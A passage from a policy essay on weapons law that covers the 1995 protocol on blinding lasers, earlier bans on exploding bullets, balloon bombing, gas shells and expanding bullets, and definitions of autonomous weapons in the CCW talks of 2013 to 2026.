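| 50 m | 51 mm | 98 W/m² | almost 4 times as high |
| 99 m | 100 mm | 25.4 W/m² | equal |
| 300 m | 301 mm | 2.8 W/m² | one ninth |

Exposure limits include a safety margin, so this beam could permanently damage someone's sight only at distances shorter than 99 metres, and a person at 90 metres would probably escape injury. But the same device can burn a retina at 10 metres and only dazzle someone at 300, especially at night, so whether it is a blinding weapon or a dazzler depends on how far away the victim is.

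A limit on power alone would also have been easy to evade. A laser with half the power and half the spread has a hazard distance of about 140 metres, so the weaker device is dangerous at a longer range. Negotiators could have limited the hazard distance itself, but that would have prohibited equipment that armies regarded as indispensable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Summary of Mil-Handbook-828* reproduces US military safety tables that list the M1 tank's rangefinder as hazardous out to 7 kilometres for the naked eye and 25 kilometres for someone looking through ordinary binoculars. The laser in the OH-58D scout helicopter's sight is listed as hazardous to the naked eye out to 35 kilometres. Norinco advertised that its purpose-built weapon, the ZM-87, could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. These figures are not directly comparable, because Norinco's refers to actual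 injury and the American ones to a cautious safety limit, but a rule strict enough to exclude the ZM-87 would very likely have excluded many ordinary targeting lasers too.

A rule about wavelength would have been more practical. Light at 1,540 nanometres lies outside the band that the eye focuses on the retina, and the same tables give a hazard distance of zero for MELIOS, a hand-held American rangefinder that uses it. States could have agreed to replace older rangefinders with such models. Lasers that guide bombs would have been harder to change. The American LANTIRN pod, which fighter aircraft carry for night attacks, had a training mode with a hazard distance of zero, but in combat mode its beam was hazardous out to 22.7 kilometres. States would have needed exceptions to a wavelength rule to keep the dangerous lasers they considered necessary, and those exceptions would again have had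 to refer to purpose.

### Five devices under Article 1

In the absence of any physical limit, applying Article 1 means asking what each device is for.

| Device | What its makers designed it to do | Under Article 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tank rangefinder | Measure distance | Permitted |
| Dazzler | Overwhelm sight for a short time | Permitted, if that is truly the design |
| Laser against electronic sensors | Disable cameras and night-vision equipment | Permitted, unless blinding people is another function |
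| Laser aimed at a soldier with binoculars | Injure the eye through magnifying lenses | Disputed |
| High-energy anti-drone laser | Burn or disable an aircraft | Permitted |

The rangefinder is the easiest case, although it may be the most dangerous of the first three devices to an unprotected eye. Whether a dazzler is legal depends more on what its makers can show about their intent. A sensor that cuts the power when someone comes too close is good evidence that they did not want to blind anyone. But their claim to have designed a dazzler is hard to believe if the beam would destroy sight at the distances where soldiers normally expect to use it. The protocol has no procedure for deciding whether a device is a dazzler or a blinding weapon.

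The protocol bans lasers designed to blind, so a laser designed to attack electronic sensors can be legal even if it is powerful enough to blind. The Army described the LCMS, since cancelled, as a weapon against equipment. An outsider who captured one could have quickly measured its beam, but would still have needed the Army's plans to determine whether the protocol banned it.

The protocol is hardest to apply to lasers that blind people through binoculars. Doswald-Beck's argument shows that Article 3 does not excuse deliberately blinding someone who is using binoculars, but Article 3 is an exception and matters only if the ban applies in the first place. Article 1 covers weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision, and a soldier looking through binoculars has enhanced vision. Read literally, Article 1 does not cover a laser designed only to blind people through magnifying optics, and the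 precautions in Article 2 do not protect its victims either. The best reply is that a beam that blinds through binoculars at long range will also blind naked eyes nearer to the source, so the weapon's designers would struggle to argue that they meant it only for use against people with binoculars. Even so, reasonable lawyers could classify this weapon differently, so the ban is not fully specifiable on this point.

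Anti-drone lasers hardly existed as weapons when states wrote the protocol. They are designed to damage machines, so Article 1 does not apply, and any blindness from a stray beam or a reflection would count as incidental. Article 2 still requires precautions, and with such a powerful beam these would include checking what lies behind the target. The protocol does not prohibit using such a laser to burn a person. Whether that was lawful would depend on the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

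### The Army memo of November 1995

The first official attempt to read the ban narrowly came on 1 November 1995, nineteen days after its adoption, when W. Hays Parks signed a memorandum on what the protocol meant for US Army programmes. Parks was the Army's special assistant for law-of-war matters and had written its 1994 legal review of the LCMS. Peters reports that Parks concluded states had sought to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers. Parks wrote that states had not agreed that blinding an individual enemy with a laser was illegal or caused unnecessary suffering.

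Part of this was accurate, since the negotiations had not produced a general ban on deliberate blinding. But Article 1 does not mention the number of victims. A rifle-mounted laser blinds one person at a time, so under the Army's reading the protocol would have permitted almost exactly the kind of weapon that had prompted it.

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, who had supported the ban from the start, wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in April 1996 that this interpretation would make the protocol "meaningless". Perry rejected the interpretation on 8 May, telling Evans that both the treaty and Pentagon policy prohibited using lasers specifically designed to blind, even against an individual soldier. He acknowledged that the protocol did not cover research, development or production, but said the department had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited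 from using".

Perry's letter settled the question only for the United States. The protocol set up no court or committee that could have ruled on the memo. The memo became public because members of Congress obtained it and objected, but another government might have kept a similar opinion secret.

### Is it better to blind than to kill?

The Army's lawyers had argued since 1988 that a laser injury was more humane than the wounds from comparable weapons. The most common objection to the ban starts from the same idea. A soldier who follows the general law of war may shoot an enemy, bury him under rubble or burn him with a high-energy laser, but he may not use a laser designed to blind the enemy and leave him alive.

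An essay in Just Security, a journal on law and national security, develops this objection. It disputes the ICRC's claim that blind people are virtually unable to work or live independently, pointing out that many lead productive lives, and adds that bionic eyes are beginning to restore some sight. More broadly, it argues that treaties on particular weapons lock in the science and emotions of the moment when they were written. In 1991, for example, American tanks with ploughs buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches. The law allowed this but forbade driving the soldiers out with tear gas. The essay argues for judging every weapon by its effects under the general rules instead.

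Peters gives figures to support the usual reply, that soldiers who aren't blinded are more likely to suffer a wound that heals than to die. Rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. An army that blinded its enemies might also still kill them. Peters cites a Pentagon consultant, Colonel Sam Gardiner, who said the theory behind using non-lethal technology in the Gulf War was to stop the enemy and then destroy him with conventional weapons.

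This reply is convincing about armies but less so about individual encounters. A sentry who faces one attacker and has only a rifle may kill a man whom a laser would have left alive. The ban accepts some deaths like this to prevent a larger number of permanent injuries, and whether that tradeoff is right depends on how soldiers would have used the weapon. If the laser had been an addition to the rifle, as the LCMS was, there would probably have been more blind veterans and not many fewer deaths.

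The complaint that a treaty locks in the science of its time applies less to this treaty than to others. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as loss of vision that is irreversible and uncorrectable. If surgeons learned to repair burned retinas reliably, the ban would stop covering lasers that cause such burns, without any amendment. Dazzlers are also legal, so armies can still have a non-lethal laser.

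### The record since 1998

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998 (United Nations, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, 1995). By March 2025, 111 of the 128 states in the CCW had joined the protocol, including China, Russia and the United States. Iran and North Korea have never joined the CCW, so the protocol does not bind them.

The protocol still has no verification system. FAS notes that it also has no sanctions for violations and does not require states to disclose the types and stocks of blinding lasers they already have. No inspector has ever looked for the weapons, so the protocol's good record is based on the absence of known victims.

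Since the protocol took effect, there has been no publicly proven case of a party using or transferring a laser weapon designed to blind. The clearest injuries came from dazzlers, which American and British troops used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Vice, citing Wired, reports that a series of "friendly fire" accidents in 2009 blinded one American soldier in one eye and sent three others out of Iraq for treatment. Article 1 did not apply because the soldiers had used dazzlers, and an injury to one eye would not normally meet the definition in Article 4. The accidents still raise doubts about whether the Army took every feasible precaution.

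Reports about other countries' lasers are harder to assess. In April 1997 a US Navy officer and a Canadian pilot reported eye injuries after their helicopter flew past a Russian merchant ship, the Kapitan Man, off Washington state. A search of the ship found no laser, and the protocol was not yet in force. In 2003 American officials said someone in North Korea had illuminated two US Army helicopters with a laser, possibly a ZM-87. Nobody was hurt. If the weapon was a ZM-87, China may have supplied it, but a transfer before the protocol took effect would not have broken the ban.

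China has faced the most accusations. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from the Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, but China denied this. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding crew members on one of its vessels in the South China Sea. China replied that its crew had used a hand-held device to measure speed and distance. In November 2025 the British defence secretary said that the Russian ship Yantar had shone lasers at the pilots of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft.

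None of these incidents is a proven violation, though at least some probably happened much as the accusers described, and shining any laser at a pilot is dangerous. All of them took place outside armed conflict, where the protocol may not apply, and none produced evidence that a state had used a device designed to cause permanent blindness. The facts of an exposure can also be hard to establish. After an incident with a Soviet ship in 1987, American intelligence said that a laser had impaired a co-pilot's sight for ten minutes. Peters notes that two laser experts doubted the account, because bright light can cause such temporary blindness without injury only if the eye has adapted to the dark, and because nobody else in the aircraft had been affected.

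High-energy lasers have moved from trials into service. In December 2025, Israel received its first Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts for shooting down rockets and drones. It is half a million times as powerful as the laser in the calculation above. Armies have therefore accepted lasers that could easily blind people, but for a purpose that Article 1 does not prohibit. Research on eye injuries has also continued. In 2000, according to Vice, US Air Force researchers told a laser journalist that they were studying which laser settings would damage the cornea most, in order to protect American soldiers. The same knowledge would help someone design a blinding weapon, and the protocol permits the research whatever its purpose.

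### Did the ban cause the restraint?

Few armies seem to have wanted blinding lasers badly. Perry's senior officers showed little interest in them, and the weapons had practical defects. Governments that never accepted the protocol are not bound by it, yet apart from the uncertain North Korean incident, there is little public sign that they have fielded such lasers. This suggests that low demand explains much of the restraint, though the evidence is weak, since those governments are secretive and may also have wished to avoid the stigma.

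Low demand cannot fully explain why these lasers were abandoned. The Pentagon ended the LCMS programme only weeks after the Army signed a production contract. Doswald-Beck wrote in 1996 that Norinco had apparently withdrawn its laser from the market. Both decisions came soon after governments began to treat blinding as disgraceful, and no technical discovery in those months made the lasers less useful.

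The timing also shows that the Americans stopped for reasons other than legal obligation. The United States formally accepted the protocol only in January 2009, more than thirteen years after it cancelled the LCMS. Until then, its restraint rested on Perry's policy, the reaction he could expect from Congress, and the other ways his officers had to destroy the same targets. When American commanders in Iraq wanted a laser to use on people, mainly to warn off drivers approaching checkpoints and convoys, they bought dazzlers. Permanently blinding a driver would have defeated that purpose, so they gave up very little by complying with the protocol.

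## Earlier bans on weapons not yet in wide use

Governments had tried several times before the laser ban to prohibit weapons before they were in wide use. In 1868 they banned exploding bullets; in 1899, bombs dropped from balloons and shells that spread gas; in 1976, hostile changes to the environment; and in 1980, weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Both 1899 bans had failed by 1915, and armies have since found ways around much of the 1868 ban.

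### Exploding bullets

In 1863 Russian military engineers invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that a rifleman could blow up an ammunition wagon. In 1867 they modified it to also explode on contact with soft material, such as the human body, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to renounce such bullets, and delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg in 1868.

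In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (ICRC, 1868), the delegates agreed not to use any projectile under 400 grams that is "either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances". Anyone with a captured round, a set of scales and some knowledge of explosives could apply this rule. The 400-gram limit had no medical basis, and *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) calls it an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. But the delegates had a reason to treat the two differently. An ordinary bullet already disables the man it hits, so an explosive charge only makes his wound worse, whereas an artillery shell disables many men by exploding. The preamble condemns weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", and *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015)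 traces the modern rule against unnecessary suffering to this passage.

The Tsar was reportedly worried about the welfare of troops, but during the talks the Russians also said they feared an expensive arms race. Britain and France resisted any wider rule on new weapons. The British, who had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on technology to compensate, argued that regulation would hold back development. Sweden, which led the campaign against lasers a century later, said that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science".

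The ban applied only "in case of war among themselves", and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side. Britain had pressed for this limit, which left it free to fire exploding bullets in its colonial wars. Major Fosbery, a British officer, had used them since 1863 to judge distances in steep mountains, and reported that they also had a "strong moral effect" on an enemy. So the bullets were already in use when the ban was agreed, but not yet widely.

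Nineteen states eventually joined, but armies later wanted explosive rounds below the weight limit for shooting at aircraft and light vehicles. Draft rules for air warfare already allowed such rounds in 1923. Trobec notes that 40-millimetre grenades and 20-millimetre cannon shells, which are now common, violate the declaration as written. Governments that adopted exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds reasoned that the ban did not apply because they had designed the rounds to damage equipment.

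Lawyers now disagree about how much of the 400-gram rule survives. The ICRC says customary law forbids firing exploding bullets at people. The United States rejects this and appears to accept only a ban on projectiles designed specifically to explode inside the body. On the American view, a weight limit that anyone could check with scales has become a test of the designer's intent, much like the test in the laser protocol. This history suggests that a physical limit on lasers might not have lasted either.

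### Bombs from balloons

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 produced a broader ban that lasted only five years. States agreed not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature", according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* (1899). The phrase "other new methods of a similar nature" was wide enough to cover the aeroplane, which nobody had yet flown.

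States agreed to ban the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons because these could not be aimed accurately. They limited the ban to five years because they expected someone to build a steerable, more accurate airship soon and did not want to renounce it before they had seen it. Britain refused to ratify even this temporary ban. Lord Wolseley had urged the British forces to experiment with dropping bombs from balloons, arguing that better weapons make up for smaller numbers. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

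When states met again in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and no longer wanted a ban. Britain now supported one because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewal (lagen.nu, *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, 1907). The new text was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so the declaration is still formally in force between the states that accepted it.

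In November 1911 an Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aircraft, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Italy had ratified the 1899 ban but did not join its renewal. By the end of the First World War every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

The wording would have covered the new machines, so a loophole did not cause this failure. The expiry date made agreement easier in 1899, but it also meant governments had to decide again just as they were learning which of them would gain from air power.

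### Gas shells and the words "sole object"

The same conference banned "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) limits this ban, like the one on bullets, to wars between the parties. Nobody had developed such shells, and few governments thought they would need them. Gas also resembled poison, which the customs of war had long prohibited, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the ban as an application of that rule. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that no one could yet prove an undeveloped weapon inhumane, and the United States did not join the declaration.

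The gas shells banned in 1899 are a better example of a weapon banned before anyone had used it in battle than the exploding bullets banned in 1868. Doswald-Beck, however, described the laser ban as the first of this kind since 1868.

The word "sole" was probably meant to keep the ban from covering ordinary high-explosive shells, which also give off poisonous fumes. When Britain joined in 1907, the English version in its notification, printed in FCDO (1907), omitted the word and referred only to projectiles "the object of which" was to spread gas, but the authentic text was the French one.

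Armies tested the limits of the ban soon after war began. From August 1914 the French used tear-gas rifle grenades, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. That October, near Neuve-Chapelle, the Germans fired shrapnel shells containing an irritant at British and Indian troops, who did not notice the chemical. The shells also scattered shrapnel, so spreading the irritant was not their only purpose. Jones concludes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that Germany was therefore "technically not breaking" the agreement.

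The attack that made gas notorious avoided the ban in a different way. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. The ban covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, and the Germans had fired none. A month later, a member of the British parliament asked whether any convention prohibited gas released by other means. Mr Tennant answered for the government that the Hague text covered only projectiles, but that its aim was obviously to stop the spread of gas by any method. His answer, as recorded in Hansard (1915), cited no treaty that prohibited other methods.

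Germany defended itself by accusing the French and British of firing gas projectiles first. Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas* says that evidence published after the war confirmed French use of tear-gas grenades. By 1918 the two sides had fired as many as 66 million gas shells, according to an estimate that Watts cites, and gas had affected over a million soldiers. Clever readings of the declaration helped armies start using gas, but they cannot explain shelling on this scale. Both sides used the weapon that the declaration had named once they believed it might break the stalemate in the trenches.

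The negotiators in Vienna avoided the first of these gaps by covering lasers whether blinding was their only combat function or one of several. Applying similar wording to the gas ban shows how much difference that wording would have made.

| Weapon | Text of 1899 | Same text with "sole object or one of its objects" |
|---|---|---|
| Shell filled only to spread poison gas | Banned | Banned |
| Shell that scatters both shrapnel and poison gas | Arguably permitted | Banned |
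| Cylinder that releases poison gas into the wind | Permitted | Permitted |

Even with better wording, the 1899 ban on gas projectiles would not have covered Germany's attack at Ypres, because Germany released the gas from cylinders. The laser protocol has a similar limit. It covers only lasers, although the ICRC had proposed in 1994 that the ban cover every means of blinding.

Later treaties on gas applied regardless of how it was delivered. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers the use in war of "all asphyxiating, poisonous, and other gases". Experts at the League of Nations then developed an approach that The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, calls the General Purpose Criterion. It prohibits a whole class of substances except when held for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry. States used it in the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons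 (1993). This approach covers new chemicals and new ways of spreading them from the start, but inspectors have to ask why a factory holds its chemicals.

### Weather and invisible fragments

The 1976 convention on environmental warfare prohibits "military or any other hostile use of environmental modification techniques" that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and that a state uses to harm another party. These techniques deliberately manipulate natural processes, for example by changing the weather. The United States had seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972, hoping that heavier rain would block supply routes. But nobody had a reliable way to steer a storm or set off an earthquake, so states were mostly renouncing things they could not yet do.

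An effect need only be widespread, long-lasting or severe to count as a violation. The negotiators recorded that they understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season. A day of artificial rain over one valley would therefore be legal unless it did severe harm. An outsider could measure a flood against these thresholds, but would find it much harder to prove that another government had caused the rain.

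Watts compares the convention with a rule in the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits methods of war expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, so the threshold is higher than the convention's, but the rule also covers ordinary weapons. The United States accepted the convention but does not accept the 1977 rule as general law. By 2015 the convention had 77 parties and the 1977 addition had 174, so many states evidently saw less need for the convention, which is the narrower ban.

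The CCW's first protocol, a single sentence, prohibits any weapon "the primary effect of which is to injure by fragments" that "in the human body escape detection by X-rays". Because it says "primary" rather than "sole", a weapon with some minor second effect is still banned. Armies can still use plastic parts in a weapon that wounds mainly with metal.

Watts found no record of serious disagreement over this protocol. No army appears to have deployed such weapons widely, and none had much reason to want them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 120 parties as of July 2024. Because the ban has been easy to keep, it is weak evidence of whether states will give up something they want.

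### The argument for acting early

A 2025 article in the journal *International Affairs* examines what states can gain by regulating a weapon before armies have used it extensively, drawing on the cases of exploding bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. The article argues that such regulation is most likely to succeed when governments expect little military benefit from the weapon and think using it would be seriously wrong.

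A state may support a ban on a weapon because it expects the weapon to be very useful to its rivals, as Britain did with aircraft in 1907. Campaigners can use such fears, but the state may withdraw its support if its military calculation changes.

Governments readily accepted the ban on gas shells when the shells looked unimportant, then abandoned it when they had a reason to try gas in the First World War. A ban is easier to pass when governments expect little of the weapon, but its survival depends on how useful the weapon later proves, which negotiators may have misjudged. The ban on blinding lasers has so far held up better.

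The article's second argument concerns public alarm. A campaign against a future weapon has no victims to show, so it has to point to the victims of similar weapons. In 1994 the ICRC put a picture of soldiers blinded by gas on the cover of its brochure about laser weapons. Supporters of the gas ban could likewise draw on an old revulsion against poison. The article warns that campaigners who stress the danger of something nobody has seen must avoid groundless exaggeration. Analogies also work better for some weapons than for others. Lasers and gas can both blind soldiers, so the comparison was direct. A bomb dropped from a balloon injured people in much the same way as a shell fired from a gun, so that comparison was less likely to alarm people.

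The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a blog post from 2019, argues that the best time to ban a weapon is just before it is ready for battle, when governments can see that the danger is real but no army yet depends on it. The laser ban supports this, since ministries that had dismissed the subject changed their minds because of Norinco's sales leaflet and the American programmes. Aircraft are a counterexample, because working machines were also imminent in 1907, and France, Germany and Italy responded to their arrival by keeping their options open. Governments pay attention when a weapon is imminent, but some may decide that they want it.

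The paper's boldest claim is that even a failed ban can be valuable, because later negotiators can build on its wording and on the expectations it created. The paper argues that judging a ban at a single moment is misleading, since states revise law over many decades.

### Dum-dum bullets

In the 1890s, British troops in the colonies complained that their new rifles made small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. In response, the ammunition works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a bullet that expanded inside the body and tore a much larger wound. Finabel (2026) points out that earlier soft lead bullets had also flattened on impact, before manufacturers began to use harder metals.

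Members of the British parliament asked in 1898 whether the new bullet violated the declaration of 1868. The government correctly answered that it did not, because the bullet expanded without exploding. Ministers had more difficulty answering the charge that they were ignoring the declaration's spirit. At The Hague the next year, most states supported a ban on bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Sir John Ardagh, representing Britain, argued that it needed such bullets against "savage" opponents who kept charging after two or three wounds. The president of the commission considering the ban replied that the proposed wording resembled language Britain had already approved in 1868.

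Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets in 1907, partly to protect its reputation. The United States never joined but has indicated that it would follow the terms in wars between states. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime but does not mention exploding ones, so the ban on expanding bullets is now more secure than the earlier ban on exploding bullets that it grew from. It has also acquired exceptions. Some lawyers accept expanding bullets in hostage rescues, because a bullet that stays in its target is less likely to hit someone behind.

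The case supports part of the claim. The 1868 declaration gave Britain's critics a principle and wording to use, though some of them also wanted to deprive Britain of a useful weapon and might have opposed the dum-dum bullet anyway. But the declaration had not failed by 1899. The case therefore shows that a narrow ban can lead to a wider one, which is more plausible than the idea that a broken ban can.

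### The bombing of cities

The balloon declaration failed, but it had some influence on later rules. During the attempt to make it permanent in 1907, states added "by whatever means" to the rule against attacking undefended towns, so that the rule would cover attacks from the air. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules that prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned air raids on Spain and China in the 1930s. A Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963, when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

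Governments also felt they had to justify themselves. When French aircraft first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, France defended the raid by claiming that the factories made poison gas. France would not have needed this excuse if it had felt that no rule applied. That sense of a rule did not prevent the raid, though, and in the Second World War both sides bombed whole cities.

States first agreed on formal rules for air attacks against targets on land in 1977, seventy years after most great powers had declined to renew the balloon ban. The negotiators drew on the earlier texts, but the destruction of cities in two world wars was a much stronger reason to act. It is hard to tell how different the 1977 rules would have been without the 1899 balloon ban.

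Taking a long view also makes the claim difficult to disprove, since a ban that has achieved nothing may still contribute to a later one. The claim can be tested against the rules that states wrote in 1922 to protect merchant ships from submarines and revived in 1930 and 1936. Each text drew on the one before, as the theory would predict, but Watts reports that no major naval power followed the rules in the Second World War and that few special rules restrict submarines today.

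The rules states eventually accepted for aircraft also differed from what they had tried in 1899. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing all bombers, but the plan failed, partly because a country could convert its civil aircraft to carry bombs. The rules of 1977 limit which targets aircraft may attack but do not ban bombing itself.

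## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks without a treaty

Since 2013, diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have faced a difficulty like the one civil aircraft posed for the plan to abolish bombers, because the sensors and software that let a weapon choose its own target are much the same as those that help a person aim one. By November 2026, the CCW's parties had a working description of autonomous weapons but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty about them.

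### From informal meetings to a common text

In November 2013 the parties decided to hold a four-day meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" the following May. They held two more informal meetings before the review conference of December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party could attend. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. These confirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but they prohibited nothing.

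In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties later restated it. An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of recommended practices, so states could draft rules together without deciding whether they would be binding. Under its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, the group worked on what Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes as a "rolling text" of wording on which delegates had reached rough, provisional agreement.

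As the text developed, more states wanted to turn it into a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) thought the group might still fail to reach consensus, because states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was and how humans should control one.

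The outcome was in doubt until the last day, 4 September 2026, when Le Poidevin (2026) reported US and Russian resistance in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The chairman proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and called delegates back at 7.30 that evening. They then adopted a report by consensus. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, while Løvold calls it heavily watered down. Both assessments are fair, since the report contains the first description of these weapons that the whole group accepted, but Türkiye, for one, accepted it only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

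### Four definitions

The US Defense Department adopted one of the earliest official definitions. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and could stop. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

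The ICRC's definition is about as broad. It covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC explains that a person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. That person does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

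China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 working paper. To meet it, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill regardless of the circumstances or the target, learn from its surroundings, and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon. China announced the same month that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under its own definition, that ban would not have required it to give up any weapon it is known to have.

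How broadly each government or organisation defines autonomous weapons depends partly on the consequences of the definition. The American directive determines which projects need approval from senior officials, so a broad definition means some extra paperwork for the Pentagon. China was describing something that states might ban, so a broad definition could have required it to give up weapons. The ICRC can accept a broad definition because it wants to ban only the weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

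The expert group's September 2026 text resembles the American and Red Cross definitions but adds lethality as a condition. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Delegates had argued over almost every word of this text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists some of the changes the chairman made to the draft before the 2026 sessions. He replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life", and removed a passage defining "lethal". He also restored the word "identify" beside "select and engage", although some delegations feared it would narrow the definition. For example, a weapon that fires at anything that moves arguably selects a target without identifying it, so the definition might not cover it.

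The GGE on LAWS's draft as of December 2025 referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final text describes them only as "operating together". According to EJIL: Talk!, the older phrase limited the definition to components that a weapon needed to work. For example, a missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. The chairman said that the new wording had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently.

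Sari doubts this, because modern forces often link many sensors, computers and weapons in a network. One drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest missile launcher may fire. Different machines may do these jobs in the next attack. Under the new wording, it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination of them is the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the text could even cover a surveillance drone just because it can feed information into such an attack. States might then have to review the drone's legality as if it were a weapon.

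The chairman also settled how to read "capable". Before the adoption, he stated for the record that the description "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. In 1995, states made the opposite choice and banned only lasers designed to blind. Under the expert group's approach, the laser protocol would have covered every tank rangefinder able to burn a retina.

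### Four weapons under the four definitions

The definitions can be compared by applying them to the same weapons. One is a ship's automatic missile defence, such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile, though the crew can stop it. Another is a loitering munition, which circles over an area searching for a target. The Israeli Harpy searches for signals from enemy radars and dives onto a radar without an operator's approval.

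The third example is a small drone whose pilot has picked out a vehicle on a screen. Jamming cuts the radio link, but the drone's software tracks the vehicle and completes the attack. The last is an ordinary landmine that explodes under whoever steps on it.

| Weapon | US Defense Department | ICRC | China, 2018 | Expert group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered | Probably covered, if it could also kill people |
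| Loitering munition that finds its own targets | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered | Covered, if the attack could kill people |
| Drone that completes an attack on a chosen vehicle | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | A rudimentary autonomous weapon | Not covered | Unclear |

The missile defence probably meets the condition about death in the expert group's text, even though a gun that shoots down an unmanned missile does not normally kill anyone. The chairman said that "capable" also governs the manner of attack, and the same gun could shoot down an aircraft with a pilot inside. An outsider would have to ask what else the gun could hit, which is easier to find out than what its designers intended. However, the definition then includes equipment that hardly anyone proposes to ban.

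The Harpy is the clearest case under three of the definitions. People specify the kind of signal it searches for, but the weapon selects which radar to destroy. The chairman explained that a system still counts as autonomous if people specify only a category of targets and the system selects which objects within it to attack. But he treated a "specific group of targets", such as one enemy formation that the attackers have identified, as determined by people.

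That distinction probably excludes the drone, since its pilot chose the vehicle before losing contact. The American directive reaches the same result, and it requires semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be built so that they do not choose new targets if communications fail. But if the vehicle drives behind a building, another of the same model comes out, and the drone switches to it, the drone has selected a target that no person chose. Two drones that look identical could therefore belong in different categories because of how their software handles a lost target.

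Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether they include landmines. The American directive explicitly excludes them. The ICRC considers them rudimentary autonomous weapons, because their victims set them off and the soldiers who laid them do not know who those victims will be. A simple mine meets four of China's five conditions, since it is lethal, unsupervised, indiscriminate and, once armed, hard to stop, but it fails the fifth because it cannot learn. The Harpy, which is far more sophisticated, seems to meet fewer of the conditions. Under the expert group's text, a lawyer could argue that a pressure plate identifies nothing, or that the minelayer identified the target in advance as anyone heavy enough to press it.

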